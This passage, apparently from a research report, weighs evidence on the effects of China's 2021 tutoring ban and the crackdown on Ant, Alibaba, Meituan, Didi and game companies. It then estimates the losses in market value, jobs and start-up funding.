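By the mothers' answers, the national share of children with some tutoring rose from 38 percent in 2019 to 66 percent in 2023. Those averages are much less reliable than the comparison between cities. Members of a survey website are mostly young and live disproportionately in richer regions, and a questionnaire about Double Reduction would appeal most to mothers who cared about tutoring. About 37 percent of the mothers had education beyond senior high school, compared with 13 percent in a national survey, and 61 percent of the children were boys. Weighting the answers to match the population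 only partly corrects for this. Mothers may also forget a class from 2019 more easily than one from last month, which would make tutoring seem to grow.

In 2023, 87 percent of tutored children attended an institution, slightly more than in 2019, despite the reported closures. Liu and colleagues also counted tutoring institutions on Gaode, a Chinese map app, and found little decline. Many were probably arts and sports centres, including some former maths centres, so the number of teaching rooms that emptied was far smaller than the ministry's closure figures suggest.

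### The national surveys

Ding, Lei and colleagues found the opposite in *When the Load Lightens*. They used the China Family Panel Studies, which revisit a nationally representative sample of families every two years, to compare pupils in grades 1 to 9 with senior high pupils, whom the policy affected much less. By 2022 the younger pupils were less likely to have a tutor and had an hour less tutoring a week, and their families spent substantially less. Their depressive symptoms also eased slightly, by 0.079 standard deviations.

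Liu and colleagues tested their own method on the same panel and estimated a 0.5-point rise in enrolment, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 28. Their 2022 data included only about 1,400 children from 181 cities. The estimate is too uncertain to confirm or contradict their result.

The two teams also made different comparisons: Ding and colleagues measured what happened to younger pupils compared with older ones across the whole country, while Liu and colleagues compared cities with each other. Both could be right if tutoring fell nationally but fell less in cities with more reports. The year also matters, because the 2022 panel covers a period of strict enforcement and Covid lockdowns. BNN Bloomberg (2023) interviewed parents in several cities and found that many households were spending more, especially since the start of that year's summer holidays,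 the first after Covid restrictions ended.

Using senior high pupils for comparison has problems of its own. Officials restricted their tutoring too, though less, which would make the ban's effect look too small. Some companies also put more effort into senior high classes once they could no longer sell the others, which would make the effect look too large. Chen and others (2025) make a similar comparison between school grades using the China Household Finance Survey. Liu and colleagues object that this treats every city as if it had enforced the policy equally. The objection is fair, but comparing grades can pick up a change that all cities shared, which Liu and colleagues' method can't.

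Peking University runs a third national survey, which has asked families about education spending in four rounds since 2017. Wei Yi's *减负政策的短期效果评估* (2024) used it to assess the policy's short-term effects. According to an AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024), the study found that participation in academic tutoring had fallen to 13.5 percent in 2023 and that the gap between what rich and poorer families spent had widened. The 66 percent from the online survey isn't directly comparable because it includes arts and sports, but most of the difference between the two figures probably comes from who answered each survey.

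Average household spending on academic tutoring fell 39 percent, from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 yuan in 2022, according to an AI-generated digest of the later Caixin report. Total family spending on education did not decline.

Whether children's tutoring hours fell as much as spending depends on the price. If all families had faced price rises like Pan's and Cheng's, of around 45 percent, the hours they bought would have dropped by nearly 60 percent (0.61 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.42). If they had all paid the lower legal fees that the ministry reported, hours would hardly have changed. The drop was probably closer to 60 percent, since so few legal academic centres were left. But families may have hidden illegal lessons from the interviewers, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

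Pang, Xue and Xiao (2025), in *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, found that poorer and middle-income families cut back on academic tutoring, while privileged families showed no significant change. They concluded that the policy had achieved its goal. Liu and colleagues would see the same pattern as a failure, because the poorest children lost the most help. They disagree about whether the policy was meant to save families money or to make competition fairer, and the government had promised both.

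Official accounts were milder. In spring 2023 the China National Children's Center, a state institution, worked with university researchers to survey children's lives outside school in 12 cities. Zhang Chunni and colleagues (2024) report from the survey that parents' burden of helping with homework had eased somewhat, but that families were still keen on tutoring and anxious. A companion report found that schools were keeping homework under control, while better-off and urban children did more learning outside school. The ministry's figure on lower fees, like its count of closures, covers only the legal market.

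Some researchers have used internet searches to detect those families. Liu and colleagues found that searches for one-to-one tutoring on Baidu, China's main search engine, surged after the announcement, while searches for tutoring classes dipped only slightly. This is good evidence that parents quickly thought of private tutors, but weak evidence of how many hired one, since worried parents may search without hiring anyone and well-connected parents can find a tutor without searching.

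### Why demand survived

Parents bought tutoring largely to improve their child's position relative to other children. If every family had stopped at once, the rankings would have stayed much the same and everyone would have saved money. But any one family could still gain by continuing in secret, and none could be sure that the others had stopped. The ban did not add places at good senior high schools or universities. According to Caixin, a 2022 survey by the researcher Yu Hui found that nearly 90 percent of parents would not give up their children's academic tutoring.

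*Family socio-economic status and parental education anxiety*, a survey of parents, found that those who thought the policy more effective were also more anxious. The study attributes this to fear that other families were getting around the rules. The correlation can't establish the cause, and anxious parents may follow the policy more closely. Baumber (2025), in *Purposes and Effects on English Language Learning Participants*, heard similar worries in interviews with 30 parents, teachers and former students.

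Zhou Zikun, Lei Xiaoyan and Shen Yan (2023) found that the government's earlier attempts to lighten pupils' workload, from 2005 to 2018, had little overall effect. They argued that limiting the supply of education while exams remain fiercely competitive does little to reduce the burden and makes access less equal. *When the Load Lightens*, which Lei co-wrote, found that the 2021 policy did reduce tutoring. The stricter rules may therefore have reduced the amount of tutoring where earlier rules failed, while still making access less equal, as the 2023 paper predicted.

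Teachers could meet the remaining demand because they needed almost nothing from the companies that had employed them. The 2021 rules regulated licences, shareholders, bank accounts and advertisements, and a tutor with three pupils can do without all of these. Parents supplied the room and found new customers by word of mouth, and the tutor needed only a textbook.

Teachers who switched to private lessons taught far fewer children. A teacher who gives 25 hours of classes a week to groups of ten provides 250 pupil-hours of tutoring, but only 25 if the lessons are individual. Online classes had been far larger. To replace all these classes with private lessons, China would have needed many times as many tutors, and university students could fill only part of the gap. This is a strong reason to think that total tutoring fell, even though many families kept or increased theirs. It also helps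 explain why prices rose and why the families with the least money dropped out first.

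## Tech platforms: the halted Ant listing, the fines and the forced changes

Alipay, Ant Group's payment app, was harder for most of China to do without than tutoring companies. In 2020 it had more than a billion users and 80 million merchants, and closing it would have disrupted ordinary shopping everywhere. Regulators kept Ant and the other big platforms open but stopped particular activities, which took anywhere from a day to several years.

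### How Ant earned money from other people's loans

Alipay began in 2004 as a way to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrived. In the first half of 2020, payments brought in only 36 percent of Ant Group's revenue, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. Lending had become the largest part of the business, with 39.4 percent of revenue, up from 24.8 percent in 2017.

Ant's two main consumer loan products were Huabei, which worked like a credit card inside the app, and Jiebei, which offered cash loans. Ant's software estimated whether each applicant would repay. Ant then passed the loan to one or more of about 100 partner banks, which put up the money and took the loss if the customer defaulted. It also bundled some loans into securities and sold them to investors. In June 2020, outstanding credit arranged through the platform for consumers and small businesses totaled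 2.15 trillion yuan, and only about 2 percent of it was on the books of Ant's own licensed lenders.

Based on figures in its prospectus, Ant earned an estimated 27.2 billion yuan from credit in the first half of 2020, excluding interest on its own lending, on an average balance of about 2.08 trillion yuan. That is roughly 2.6 percent a year, or about 260 yuan for every 10,000 yuan of loans. Ant's lending subsidiaries had supplied 200 yuan of that 10,000.

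Regulators worried about moral hazard, taking more risk because somebody else will bear the loss. Ant earned more when it arranged more loans, while the banks lost money if too many borrowers couldn't repay. Shi, in an article for a Chinese business school, names this as the reason for the crackdown on Ant. The prospectus describes a safer arrangement, in which each bank made its own decision on every loan, and Ant needed the banks to keep working with it. But a small city bank had far less data on the borrowers than Ant did, so its own check can't have added much. Banks held 1.43 trillion yuan of consumer loans that had come through technology firms by the end of June 2020, according to Gulf Today's *China issues rules to regulate online micro lending business* (2020).

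Regulators had also just dealt with a failure in online lending. The number of peer-to-peer platforms, which matched individual savers with borrowers, had grown to more than 5,000, and fraud turned out to be widespread among them. China Banking News reported that six were left by the end of September 2020.

On 2 November 2020 the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online micro-lenders. A micro-lender would have to provide at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. It could borrow no more than the value of its net assets from banks and shareholders, and no more than four times that amount by selling bonds and securitised loans. An individual could owe at most 300,000 yuan or a third of their average annual income over three years, whichever was lower. A Chinese banking researcher told China Daily that this last rule would cut off borrowers who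 had no proof of a stable income.

These ratios would have changed Ant's business a great deal. Its platform had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit, and 30 percent of that is 510 billion. A lender that can borrow five times its net assets can lend six times its net assets, so it would need at least 85 billion yuan of capital (510 ÷ 6), and Ant as a whole had 215 billion. The estimate is high because it treats every consumer loan as a joint loan, so Ant could probably have found the money. Its bigger problem would have been the share price. The offer valued Ant at about 2.1 trillion yuan, or 48 times its annualized profit for the first half of 2020, when large Chinese banks traded at around six times their profits. That valuation depended on the claim, made in the chairman's letter at the front of the prospectus, that Ant was "not a financial institution".

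### From the speech to the suspension

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, spoke at a finance conference on the Bund in Shanghai. The newsletter Interconnected's *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech* has a full translation. Ma admitted that he had been torn about whether to speak. He compared the Basel Accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, to a club for old people. He said they suited Europe's ageing banks, but China's problem was that it hardly had a financial system at all. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, and wanted lending based on big data instead. He argued that regulators were using the methods of a railway station to run an airport.

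In the same speech, Ma announced that Ant had priced its shares the night before, and the regulators he was criticising still had power over the sale. The Chinese financial press also disagreed with him. Two days later, Caixin published an analysis headlined *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020).

On Monday 2 November four regulators, including the central bank and the securities commission, called in Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu. They published almost nothing about the meeting, but the draft lending rules came out the same day. Fortune (2020) reported that Ant had been warned it would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks.

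The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on Tuesday, two days before trading was due to start. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) attributes the suspension to the regulators' interview and the change in the rules for financial technology. Either could mean that Ant no longer met the listing conditions or had not told investors enough. The decision cites an article of the rules for new listings on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Ant then froze the Hong Kong half of the sale.

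On 5 November Ant and its underwriters called off the Shanghai share sale and promised refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) calls this a responsible decision, because the new rules might change Ant's structure and profits. That argument has some merit, since anyone who bought at 48 times earnings would have owned the shares when the rules took effect. But the securities commission had cleared the sale less than two weeks earlier, and the partner banks' exposure to these loans was already known.

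### The size of the offering

Accounts of the halted listing often confuse the amount Ant planned to raise with the value of the whole company. Ant planned to sell 1.67 billion new shares in Hong Kong at HK$80 ($10.32) and the same number in Shanghai at 68.8 yuan ($10.30). The sale would have raised about $34.5 billion, the figure Tudor-Ackroyd and Ren gave in the South China Morning Post. The new shares would have made up 11 percent of Ant's 30.4 billion shares after the listing. At the same price, the whole company was worth about $313 billion.

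The underwriters also had an option to sell 15 percent more shares, which is why some reports give larger sums. Caixin's *Ant Group's IPO Will Be the Biggest Ever* (2020) put the total with the option at $39.41 billion. A Reuters report that China Daily published as *Ant Group's US$37b listing suspended in Shanghai and HK* (2020) put it at $37 billion. Any of these sums would have beaten the record of $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco set in 2019. Figures in the hundreds of billions refer to the value of the whole company, not the amount the listing would have raised.

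### Rectification, Ma's exit and the fine

The four regulators called Ant in again on 26 December 2020. Pan Gongsheng, then a deputy governor of the central bank, listed its faults in the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. Ant had poor corporate governance, had exploited gaps between regulators, had used its market position to shut out rivals and had harmed consumers. Pan made five demands. Ant had to:

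- return to its original business of payments and compete fairly in it;
- get a licence before scoring people's credit, and protect their data;
- put its financial businesses in a holding company with enough capital;
- correct its lending, insurance and wealth-management businesses;
- follow the rules on securities, funds and securitised loans.

Pan also told Ant to keep its services running normally. DW noted that the regulators had stopped short of breaking the company up.

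By the third meeting, on 12 April 2021, Ant had a rectification plan. Ant and the regulators each published a summary of it, and TechNode's *Deciphering the Ant Group rectification plan* (2021) points out that the two didn't match. According to the central bank's summary, translated in Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021), Ant had to break its "information monopoly" and shrink Yu'e Bao, once the world's largest money-market fund. Ant's statement left out both requirements. It did disclose that a new consumer finance company would run Huabei and Jiebei, a detail missing from the central bank's summary.

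Outsiders can easily confirm some of the changes. Yu'e Bao shrank by almost a fifth in the first quarter of 2021. Ant set up the consumer finance company in June 2021 and holds 50 percent of it. Regulators approved 10.5 billion yuan of new capital for the company in December 2022. The rule that platforms must fund 30 percent of joint loans took effect in January 2022, according to Pinsent Masons' *China tightens online lending rules*. Regulators also capped a bank's loans through any one platform at a quarter of the bank's core capital. Ant still continued to lend. In 2025 the consumer finance company sold its first bonds, worth 2 billion yuan, to expand its lending, according to Caixin's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market With 275 Million Debut Issue* (2025).

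Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. He had owned 34 percent of a firm that controlled just over half of Ant's shares through two partnerships, and an agreement with three colleagues gave him the final say. Afterwards he had about 6.2 percent of the votes. None of the regulators' published demands had required this, though the demand to "improve corporate governance" could be read broadly. The change also delayed any new listing, because, as Chen and Liu explain, a company must wait after a change of control for one year to list in Hong Kong, two on the STAR Market and three on China's main boards. The longest of these periods ended in January 2026.

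Regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan in July 2023, including confiscated earnings. Hong Kong Free Press reported that their reasons included consumer protection, money-laundering controls and the sale of funds. Ant had made a profit of 9.6 billion yuan in one recent quarter, so the fine was less than ten weeks' profit at that rate. On the same day, the securities commission announced that it was moving from "centralised rectification" to "normalised supervision". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, described the result as a permanent and much higher regulatory barrier.

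### Alibaba and Meituan: the end of forced exclusivity

SAMR, the competition regulator, began investigating Alibaba on 24 December 2020, two days before the second Ant meeting. The investigation concerned "choose one of two", Alibaba's practice since 2015 of pressing merchants not to open shops on rival sites or join those sites' sales events. A merchant who refused could lose its place in promotions and drop in Alibaba's search results.

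The investigation took 107 days. On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China. The law allowed up to 10 percent. SAMR also ordered the company to stop the practice and to report on its own compliance for three years. Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) covers the meeting a few days later with 34 companies, which had a month to correct their own practices.

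SAMR announced in August 2024 that Alibaba had completed its three years of correction and had stopped forcing merchants to choose between platforms. This is only moderately good evidence, because SAMR was judging the success of its own order. In December 2023 a Beijing court awarded the rival site JD.com 1 billion yuan in damages for Alibaba's exclusivity demands, but that case concerned earlier conduct. Alibaba very probably stopped demanding exclusivity openly, because merchants and JD.com would have had good reason to complain if it hadn't. Quieter pressure is harder to rule out, because a merchant whose products fall in the search results can't easily tell whether it is being punished or the ranking software has changed.

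Meituan also charged restaurants lower commissions if they stayed off rival apps, and it took deposits that they could lose if they joined one. SAMR opened an investigation in April 2021 and in October fined Meituan 3.44 billion yuan, 3 percent of its 2020 sales in China. It also ordered Meituan to return 1.29 billion yuan of deposits. Compliance with that order was simpler to check, since a restaurant knows whether it has its deposit back.

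### Didi: removal from the app stores

Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the CAC, the internet regulator, announced a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and a few days later it ordered them to remove 25 more. A handful of app stores serve almost all Chinese phones, so the CAC needed only a few companies to cooperate, and anyone with a phone could check that they had obeyed.

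The CAC's ban on new users reduced Didi's business but did not close it. Revenue fell 19 percent, from about 174 billion yuan in 2021 to 141 billion in 2022. The ban caused only part of that drop, because Covid lockdowns also kept many people at home in 2022. Competitors took advantage of the ban to recruit drivers and passengers.

Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York exchange, and its shares stopped trading there in June 2022. The CAC then finished its investigation and in July fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6 percent of its 2021 revenue and close to the 5 percent maximum in China's privacy law. It also fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each. The CAC said Didi had illegally collected about 64.7 billion pieces of personal information over seven years, including passengers' faces and screenshots from their phones. Didi could register new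 users again from January 2023.

The timing is odd for a data case, because if Didi had been breaking the rules since 2015, the listing didn't make the violations worse. Officials probably worried that American regulators could demand company records, which might reveal where Chinese officials travelled. Since February 2022, the CAC has required any platform with the personal data of more than a million users to undergo a security review before it lists abroad.

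### Games: licences and the three-hour week

In China, a company needs a licence number from the press and publication regulator before it can charge for a game. The regulator stopped issuing licences after July 2021 and started again in April 2022. It never announced or explained the freeze. Players noticed little, because companies went on selling games that already had licences. The industry's revenue in China fell by about 10 percent in 2022 and passed its 2021 level in 2023.

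The time limit on children was a separate and much more public order. On 30 August 2021 the regulator told companies to let under-18s play only between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The limit took effect two days later. Rules from 2019 had allowed 90 minutes on ordinary days. Companies enforced the new limit by linking each account to a real name and identity number.

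Tencent, the largest games company, reported an immediate effect. Minors accounted for 0.7 percent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. If adults played as much as before, minors' playing time fell by about 90 percent.

But Tencent was counting accounts that belonged to minors, so a child who played on a grandmother's account was counted as an adult. Tencent would have reported the same 0.7 percent even if every hour that disappeared from children's accounts had moved to adults' accounts. Within days of the new rule, state television found sellers renting out adult accounts for one popular game at 33 yuan for two hours. Tencent sent legal letters to trading sites and asked for face scans on accounts that looked suspicious. Face scans work against rented accounts, but they don't stop a parent who is willing to do the scan for a child.

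The best independent study covers the older limits, from 2019. David Zendle and colleagues, writing in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023, examined more than 7 billion hours of play in Chinese games before and after those rules and found no sign that heavy play had become less common. They couldn't see players' ages, however, so adults' play could have hidden a real drop among children. The 2021 limit was also much stricter, and companies enforced it harder.

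Some children certainly stopped, because they had no adult account to use or parents who wouldn't lend them one. The number who carried on is unknown. Much as with tutoring, companies could obey in full while families found a way round the rules. But parents had a stronger reason to get round the tutoring ban, and many of them wanted the gaming limit to work.

### Overdue rules or a lesson for private capital

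Analysts still disagree about why the government cracked down on the platforms. Some see ordinary regulation that came late, while others think the party wanted to show rich private companies that it was in charge.

The content of the rules supports the view that this was ordinary regulation. The draft lending rules must have been under way before Ma's speech, because central bankers don't write a set of leverage ratios in nine days. The rules also applied to every online micro-lender. Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* (2020) takes this view in its subtitle, calling the complaints "too technical to be persecution". The draft antitrust guidelines of 10 November 2020, which Akin Gump's *China Fintech* (2020) discusses together with the lending rules, also applied to platforms generally.

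Other governments were taking similar measures. China's central bank pointed to the European Union's data protection law, American antitrust cases against big technology companies and a new German competition law. The European Commission had fined Google 4.3 billion euros in 2018, partly for making phone manufacturers install its apps. An American security committee had made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr out of concern for users' data. South Korea had banned under-16s from playing online games after midnight since 2011, but was abandoning that law as China tightened its own. After the 2008 mortgage crisis, American and European regulators made lenders keep part of the loans they sold on, usually 5 percent, compared with 30 percent in China.

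The political reading explains the timing better. Regulators had allowed Ant's lending to grow for years and had cleared its prospectus, but they stopped the sale ten days after Ma publicly insulted them. TechCentral's *Jack Ma's blunt words just cost him $35-billion* (2020), a column published on the day of the suspension, blamed his remarks. The Wall Street Journal reported that month, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally made the decision. Many observers also thought that Ant's growth threatened the state banks. Supporters of this reading can also point to Ma's loss of control of Ant, which the published demands never mentioned. Shortly after he lost control, the party chief of Hangzhou, where Ant has its headquarters, praised the company for abiding by the party's leadership.

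Officials themselves used political language. Pan opened his December statement by citing a Politburo meeting's call to prevent "disorderly capital expansion". Pekingnology stressed that he also repeated the party's commitment to support private companies, and concluded that this was no campaign against them. That seems too generous, because officials repeat the commitment so often that it is weak evidence about any one decision. But the outcome doesn't fit a general attack on private capital well, since Ant, Alibaba, Meituan and Didi all stayed in private hands.

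The two readings are compatible if the rules are considered separately from their timing. Without the speech, Ant would probably have listed on 5 November and then faced much the same lending rules as a public company, with its new shareholders taking the loss. The speech, or the leaders' anger about it, most likely determined when the regulators acted and how much they humiliated the company, while the rules came from years of concern about lending. Similarly, Didi's data violations were real enough to support a fine, but its listing prompted the CAC to act that weekend. Neither case shows what the leaders privately wanted, and they may have had both motives.

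### What stopped and what changed direction

| Case | What officials stopped | How fast | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | The listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong | One day after the summons | Payments, and lending with more capital behind it |
| Alibaba and Meituan | Open demands for exclusivity | Four to six months from investigation to order | Online shopping and food delivery |
| Didi | New users and downloads | Immediately and within two days | Rides for existing passengers |
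| Didi | The New York listing | About 11 months | The company, without a major stock exchange |
| Games | New licences | Immediately, for about eight months | Games with licences |
| Games | Most play on children's own accounts | Two days after the notice | Adults' play, and children's play on adults' accounts |

Officials made the fast stops by giving orders to gatekeepers. A listing needs a stock exchange, a new app needs an app store and a new game needs a licence, so the companies had no way round the orders. They also had too much to lose to try evading them, unlike a bitcoin miner in a Xinjiang warehouse or a tutor in a family's living room. Exclusivity, lending practices and data collection took much longer to change, because they happened inside the companies and regulators had to rely on reports, inspections and fines.

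The halts were real but small. Officials completely stopped one share sale, Ant's, and the company still hadn't listed when the campaign ended almost three years later. They also ended a few practices, at least in the open. The rest of the campaign redirected the companies, leaving them with more capital, fewer exclusive contracts and closer supervision. The companies accepted these changes quickly, in large part because regulators were offering them a way to stay in business.

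## What the crackdowns cost and which rules were eased

The fines were a small part of what the platform companies lost. Alibaba paid a $2.8 billion fine, but the value of its US-listed shares fell by more than $400 billion between late October 2020 and September 2021, according to Reuters (2021). The pressure on platforms also reduced jobs and start-up funding, in addition to the jobs and tax revenue lost with the tutoring companies. It is hard to say how much of these losses the crackdown caused, because China had strict Covid lockdowns, a property slump and new American restrictions in the same few years.

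### Lost market value

Estimates of the loss differ mainly because they cover different companies and dates. Asia Financial's *Beijing’s Crackdown Wiped $1.1 Trillion Off Chinese Big Tech* covers five companies from November 2020 to July 2023. Fortune (2022) reported a bigger loss for just three of them because it counted from their peak in February 2021. That peak came three months after regulators stopped Ant's listing, so shares rose early in the crackdown, and some of the later fall was probably the end of a boom. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Ma’s Clash With Beijing Costs Ant, Alibaba $850 Billion* (2023) covers only Ma's two companies.

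| Companies | Period | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | October 2020 to September 2021 | over $400 billion | Reuters |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | February 2021 to August 2022 | over $1.2 trillion | Fortune |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu, JD.com | November 2020 to July 2023 | about $1.1 trillion | Asia Financial |
| Alibaba, Ant | To July 2023 | $850 billion | Bloomberg Law |

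Reports also differ on how much value Ant lost. In July 2023 it offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at $78.5 billion. Fortune (2023) compared this with $280 billion in 2020. *Alibaba and Tencent buoyed by hope of end to tech crackdown* (Murdoch and Zhu, 2023) reported a discount of 75 percent, which implies a starting value of about $314 billion. The two starting values differ by almost exactly the $34.5 billion that Ant had planned to raise. Ant never received that money, so $280 billion is the fairer starting point, and the loss was about $200 billion, or 72 percent. Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, so adding the two companies' losses would count nearly $70 billion twice.

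A fall in a company's market value can be larger than the loss to the country. Part of Alibaba's share price reflected the profits it could make by keeping merchants off rival sites. When SAMR ended that practice, some of those profits presumably passed to merchants and competitors.

Share price changes over a few days are the best evidence of regulation's effects, because a lockdown or a property slump rarely begins on the same day as an antitrust case. On 10 November 2020 SAMR published its draft antitrust rules for internet companies, and Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan lost $260 billion in market value over two days (Fortune, 2020). The draft rules probably caused most of this loss but not all of it, because Pfizer had announced the day before that its Covid vaccine worked, and investors around the world were moving money out of technology shares.

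The economist Shan Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* uses an event study, which compares a company's share price with the market index around an announcement. Alibaba's shares fell about 15 percent relative to the index after SAMR opened its investigation on 24 December 2020, or 8.5 percent on a seven-day measure. Alibaba was worth around $700 billion at the time, so the loss was roughly $60 billion to $105 billion, or 20 to 40 times the eventual fine. The shares jumped when the investigation ended. American and European investigations of American platforms had little effect on share prices when they opened, which Zhao attributes to slower procedures and less certain outcomes.

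The estimate for Alibaba includes more than the effect of SAMR's investigation, because the central bank summoned Ant for the second time two days after the investigation began. Zhao gives the change for Alibaba's rivals as minus 12 percent but argues that they gained, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

Any gain for the rivals didn't last. The shopping platform Pinduoduo lost 67 percent of its market value between 26 January and 28 December 2021, while Alibaba, which had received the record fine, lost 57 percent, according to Caixin's *China Tech Giants' Diminishing Market Cap* (2021). Penalties on individual companies therefore can't explain most of the fall. Investors either expected the new rules to reach every company or thought the whole industry was overpriced.

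Comparing groups of Chinese companies helps separate the effect of the crackdown from China's general economic problems. Fortune (2021) reported in August that an index of 98 large Chinese companies listed in the United States had dropped 52 percent since February, while the main index of mainland shares had dropped 18 percent. Covid and the property market affected both groups, so about two-thirds of the fall (34 of the 52 points) came from something particular to the companies listed abroad. The crackdown is the obvious candidate, but an American law of December 2020 also threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges if American inspectors couldn't check their auditors.

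South China Morning Post's *The swan song march?* compared seven platform companies' bonds with their shares on four dates in 2021. On average the bonds held up better, and the gap was widest for Tencent and narrowest for JD.com. Slower growth hurts shareholders, but bondholders can still be repaid if the company survives. Investors therefore seem to have expected smaller profits rather than closure, and they were right.

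The crackdown's effect is harder to isolate in 2022. China's 192 listed internet companies lost 20.2 percent of their value in the first quarter, or about 2.5 trillion yuan. The state research academy that compiled the figure blamed doubts about US listings, limits to growth and the return of Covid (Xu, 2022, *China's Listed Internet Firms Shed 20.2% in Market Value in First Quarter*). A state body had reason to leave out regulation, but the other causes were real. In the next quarter Shanghai was locked down, the economy grew by only 0.4 percent, and revenue fell at both Alibaba and Tencent. The crackdown therefore probably explains most of the loss up to the autumn of 2021 and a much smaller share of later losses.

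### Layoffs and youth unemployment

In April 2022, after reports of mass layoffs, the CAC published employment figures for 12 large internet companies. According to Global Times, 216,800 people had left the companies since July 2021 and 295,900 had joined, a net gain of 79,100. Caixin's *Chinese Internet Companies Add 79,100 Jobs in Nine Months* (2022) says the companies "cut" the 216,800, but that figure includes people who resigned. The CAC had been one of the main agencies in the crackdown and had an interest in a reassuring number. The reports of mass layoffs and the net gain could both be right, since a company can close a whole division while it hires couriers or engineers elsewhere.

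The CAC's count stopped in mid-March, before the worst quarter for layoffs. Alibaba and Tencent let go of more than 14,000 people between April and June, almost 40 percent of the tech layoffs that the tracking site Layoffs.fyi had recorded, according to BNN Bloomberg. American companies then overtook them. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon and Meta made the largest cuts in 2022, when Layoffs.fyi counted 153,160 tech layoffs, ten times as many as in 2021. Neither company faced a Chinese-style crackdown, so some of the Chinese layoffs would probably have happened anyway when the pandemic boom in online services ended. But the Chinese cuts came earlier, which fits an additional domestic cause.

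The economist Nancy Qian (2023) puts the total much higher, at hundreds of thousands of tech jobs lost since mid-2021. She attributes the losses to the pandemic, antitrust and capital rules, and the wider crackdown, but does not say how many each caused.

Youth unemployment was the most politically awkward consequence. The urban rate for 16- to 24-year-olds averaged 11.9 percent in 2019 and 17.6 percent in 2022, according to the Asian Development Bank. It reached 20.8 percent in May 2023 and 21.3 percent in June, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing it. Caixin's *Why Is China’s Youth Unemployment So High?* (2022) attributed high youth unemployment to a combination of lockdowns and the clampdowns on technology, property and tutoring.

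The monthly figures suggest that Covid raised youth unemployment more than the crackdown did. The rate was 16.2 percent in July 2021, when the government banned for-profit academic tutoring. It soon fell to 15.3 percent, the figure Tang used to illustrate the damage in *Beijing's regulatory crackdowns pose yet another hurdle for young urban jobseekers*. The rate usually falls after the summer as new graduates find work, so the drop could hide a small effect from the crackdown. The rate jumped the following spring, reaching 18.2 percent in April 2022, which China Labour Bulletin's *High unemployment rate indicates bleak job prospects for university graduates* (2022) attributed to the new Covid wave and its lockdowns.

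A rough calculation also suggests that layoffs at the platforms added little to youth unemployment. About 33 million young people were in the urban labour force in 2023, so one percentage point is about 330,000 people, and the rise from 2019 to 2022 is nearly 1.9 million. If everyone Alibaba and Tencent dismissed in the spring of 2022 had been under 25, the rate would have risen by 0.04 points. The tutoring ban could have had a much larger effect, adding 1.5 points if it left 500,000 young people without a job. The Japan Times (2023) described both industries as popular with new graduates, so the loss of future openings may have hurt more than the dismissals.

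China also had more graduates than suitable jobs long before 2021. ChinaFile's *China’s Record Urban Youth Unemployment* cites a study of Shanghai in 2018 which found that delivery workers earned an average of 6,271 yuan a month and new graduates 6,024. The crackdown and Covid made that mismatch worse but did not cause it.

### Venture funding and new companies

The most dramatic figure about the crackdown, a fall in new Chinese start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, is probably wrong. The Financial Times reported it in September 2024, Fortune's Jason Ma (2024) repeated it in *China’s startup scene is dead as investors pull out*, and The Diplomat attributed the fall to regulation. The numbers came from IT Juzi, a Beijing data company, whose founder said within days that they covered only the companies it had recorded. IT Juzi chooses which companies to list and often adds new ones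 late, so its counts for recent years are always too low.

*Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) cites a rival count from another data company, Rhino Data, which found around 10 million new companies of all kinds in 2023, 48 percent more than in 2018. That total is just as poor a guide to start-ups, since most new companies never look for venture capital. The number of companies that received private equity investment is more useful. It fell 36 percent over the same period, to 12,666, which is a serious decline but far smaller than 98 percent.

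Much of the decline in funding began before the crackdown. Elegant (2020) reported that venture investment in Chinese tech start-ups fell by about half in 2019, and that American venture investment in China, which peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018, was heading for an estimated $4 billion. Funds that raise yuan peaked at nearly $125 billion in 2017 and had raised only $5.38 billion in 2024 by September. Funds that raise dollars peaked at $17.3 billion in 2022, when the crackdown was well under way, and then fell to under $1 billion. After 2022, American limits on chip sales and on investment in Chinese technology probably deterred dollar investors more than the crackdown did, as it was already easing.

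State-run funds, which invest in yuan, came to supply about 80 percent of the venture market's capital. Some demanded their money back from start-ups that failed or didn't go public in time, and founders could become personally liable. Venture investors normally expect most of their companies to fail, but state funds find it hard to explain losses of public money.

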